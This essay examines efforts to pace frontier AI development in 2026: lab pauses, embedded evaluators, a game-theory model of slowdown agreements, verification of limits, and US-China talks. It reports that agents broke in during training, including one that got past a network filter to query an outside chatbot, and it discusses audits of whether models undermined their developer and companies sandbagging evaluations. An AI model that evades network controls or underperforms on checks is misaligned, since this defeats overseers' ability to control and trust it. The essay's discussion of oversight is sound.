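Comparing companies would be difficult too. They train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and no rival has OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft's AI chief objected that labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach, either. Pachocki expects that near that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

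OpenAI still gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, since rivals can now see how its pretraining is progressing. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" No other lab's figures were available for comparison, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, mostly because of the break-ins by their agents. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

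| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced |

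OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the August dates, and Anthropic described its pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations by outside companies. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It had evidently resumed at least some work by December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

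Each company acted alone, with no public sign that either made its pause conditional on the other's or asked the other to join. Both were repairing particular safeguards, a narrower aim than slowing progress until monitoring catches up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run, so a developer can clearly manage a pause of a few weeks, but a six-month pause would be much harder.

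Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with Amodei's later argument that developers should slow down together, but it also means that a rival considering a joint limit can't count on Anthropic to stop first.

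### What became of the embedded evaluators

OpenAI tried the idea before Amodei's essay. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and they found several new weaknesses. The researchers saw internal code and spoke to technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the devices they used could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two non-profits couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

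Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture seems to be the kind of evaluator they were objecting to.

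In October, Anthropic largely fulfilled Amodei's pledge on access by making a better arrangement with METR. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

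Six people can't see everything, though. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell sells security services, but the difference in staffing supports his concern.

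OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer, whether any model has tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

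In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. He is right that the access falls short. OpenAI gives each assessor only what a particular evaluation needs, while METR's researchers at Anthropic can look around much as an employee would. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

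Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said some former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

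### Why slowing down is harder than sharing warnings

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where both players would be better off cooperating, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. Both cheat if they play only once, but when they play repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can stop them from cheating.

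A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much cooperation depends on what a company can gain by cheating. Two companies interact over repeated rounds. Each gets 2 points per round while both cooperate and 0 if both refuse, and any cheating ends cooperation permanently. If they have agreed to share threat information, a company that cheats while the other cooperates gets 3 points in that round, because it receives warnings and gives none. If they have agreed to slow development, the cheater gets 8, because it pulls ahead while its rival waits.

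Let w be the weight a company puts on the next round. If w is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today.

1. Cooperating forever is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − w).
2. Cheating on threat sharing brings 3 once and then nothing. Cooperation holds if 2/(1 − w) is at least 3, so w must be at least 1/3.
3. Cheating on a slowdown brings 8 once. Cooperation holds if 2/(1 − w) is at least 8, so w must be at least 3/4.
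4. If cheating on a slowdown stays hidden for three rounds, the cheater gets 8 + 8w + 8w², which equals 8(1 − w³)/(1 − w). Cooperation now holds only if w³ is at least 3/4, so w must be at least about 0.91.

Companies can keep sharing threat information even when cheating goes undetected for three rounds, provided w is at least 0.69. A slowdown requires a higher w than that, even when companies detect cheating immediately.

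The weight w also falls if a company thinks the game may soon end. If it sees a one in five chance each round that somebody gains a lead nobody can catch, w can't be more than 0.8. That is enough to sustain a slowdown when cheating is detected quickly, but not when it stays hidden. Pachocki's forecast of a surge in 2027 therefore makes a limit more urgent and harder to keep.

However, the model probably overstates the difficulty of cooperation in one respect. It gives mutual refusal a payoff of 0, but companies that believe an unrestrained race is dangerous would put it lower. If they put it at −2 per round, a slowdown with immediate detection needs a weight of only 0.6. This gives developers a reason to study the dangers together even before they agree on any limit.

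Real companies differ from the two in the model in ways that mostly make cooperation harder. There are more than two of them, and some won't sign an agreement. Under the model's rules, a false alarm would end cooperation forever, so a real agreement would need milder penalties and a way to settle disputes. Once a cheater has a large enough lead, its rivals may have no effective way to punish it.

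Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield reached similar conclusions without fixed numbers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and stand to lose a lot if nobody cooperates. A company that tells a rival about a jailbreak loses almost nothing if the rival shares nothing in return, but a company that stops training for six months while its rival continues may lose its best customers. Askell and colleagues also think companies can change these conditions, such as by working on shared research problems and opening more of their work to oversight.

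*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster. Surprisingly, so can knowing one another's capabilities. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking the lead, while one who doesn't know may stay more careful.

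This is a problem for Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's scores. Developers need such information to set a common limit, but if they never agree on one, publishing it may make the race more dangerous. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't make agreements, so the model is more useful as a warning about failed talks than as an argument against holding them.

### What inspectors would have to check

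Inspectors verifying a limit would first need to know about every large training run. Such runs use thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector who can see a company's computing schedule and electricity use would probably notice one. A run on rented chips is harder to detect. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips record occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare these with the run the developer declared. They would also need to track who owns the chips.

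Inspectors would then have to measure the model. Companies that cheat on tests normally do so to make a model look better, but under a limit they would want it to look worse. A developer could hand over an earlier version and keep training the current one. Inspectors would have to choose which versions to test and give them all the same test, using text that no company had seen.

A perplexity score wouldn't measure how much the model had gained from later training, so evaluators would also need other tests, which are less reliable. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a whole system or many agents working together.

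Finally, somebody has to decide whether monitoring has improved enough to lift the limit. Inspectors could secretly train a copy of a model to misbehave and see whether the developer's monitors catch it. Because every company will want the limit lifted, the inspectors should agree on the passing score before the test.

Embedded evaluators could do some of this work, since OpenAI's assessors already have access to saved versions of models and to training data. But their current job is to assess risks and publish reports, and a report published months later would leave cheating hidden for several rounds. An inspector of a joint limit would need the right to tell the other signatories within days that a company had crossed it. A yes or no would be enough, and would reveal little about how the model works. Companies may still resist, because they already worry that evaluators could take proprietary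 information to rivals. The limit itself might also need an antitrust exemption under US law.

### China, and whether a slowdown is needed

President Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he doesn't want the United States to share its lead with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, signed the introduction to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance that the United States must win. On this view, if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose a military and economic advantage it might never get back.

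This objection is serious because Moonshot's Kimi K3 is close behind the leading American models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Supporters of pacing reply that they have never asked the United States to slow down alone, which is why the staff letter calls for an international effort. Chinese labs also train partly on the outputs of American models, so if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would slow somewhat too. But Moonshot's results suggest that Chinese labs can do a great deal themselves. American companies would probably lose their lead if they alone slowed down for a long time.

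Mark Zuckerberg doubts that the industry needs to slow down together. He said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all shown that a company can hold back work by itself. But relying on each company to do so fails when a careful company expects a careless rival to overtake it, and Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that this worry affects decisions.

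Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that defenders may soon need much smarter AI to protect infrastructure from other people's AI. He adds that this mustn't become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A limit could allow for this need by restricting new and larger models while letting companies use existing ones for defence, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing.

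After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China calls it an "AI Dialogue".

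In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't mention any limit on development or make clear whether the session planned for November had taken place.

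Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on cases of serious harm, such as an AI agent accidentally carrying out an attack that shuts down a hospital.

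Such a warning would somewhat embarrass the sender but could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, so both governments have good reason to send one. To verify a joint limit, each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or someone both trusted, examine its most advanced data centres. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
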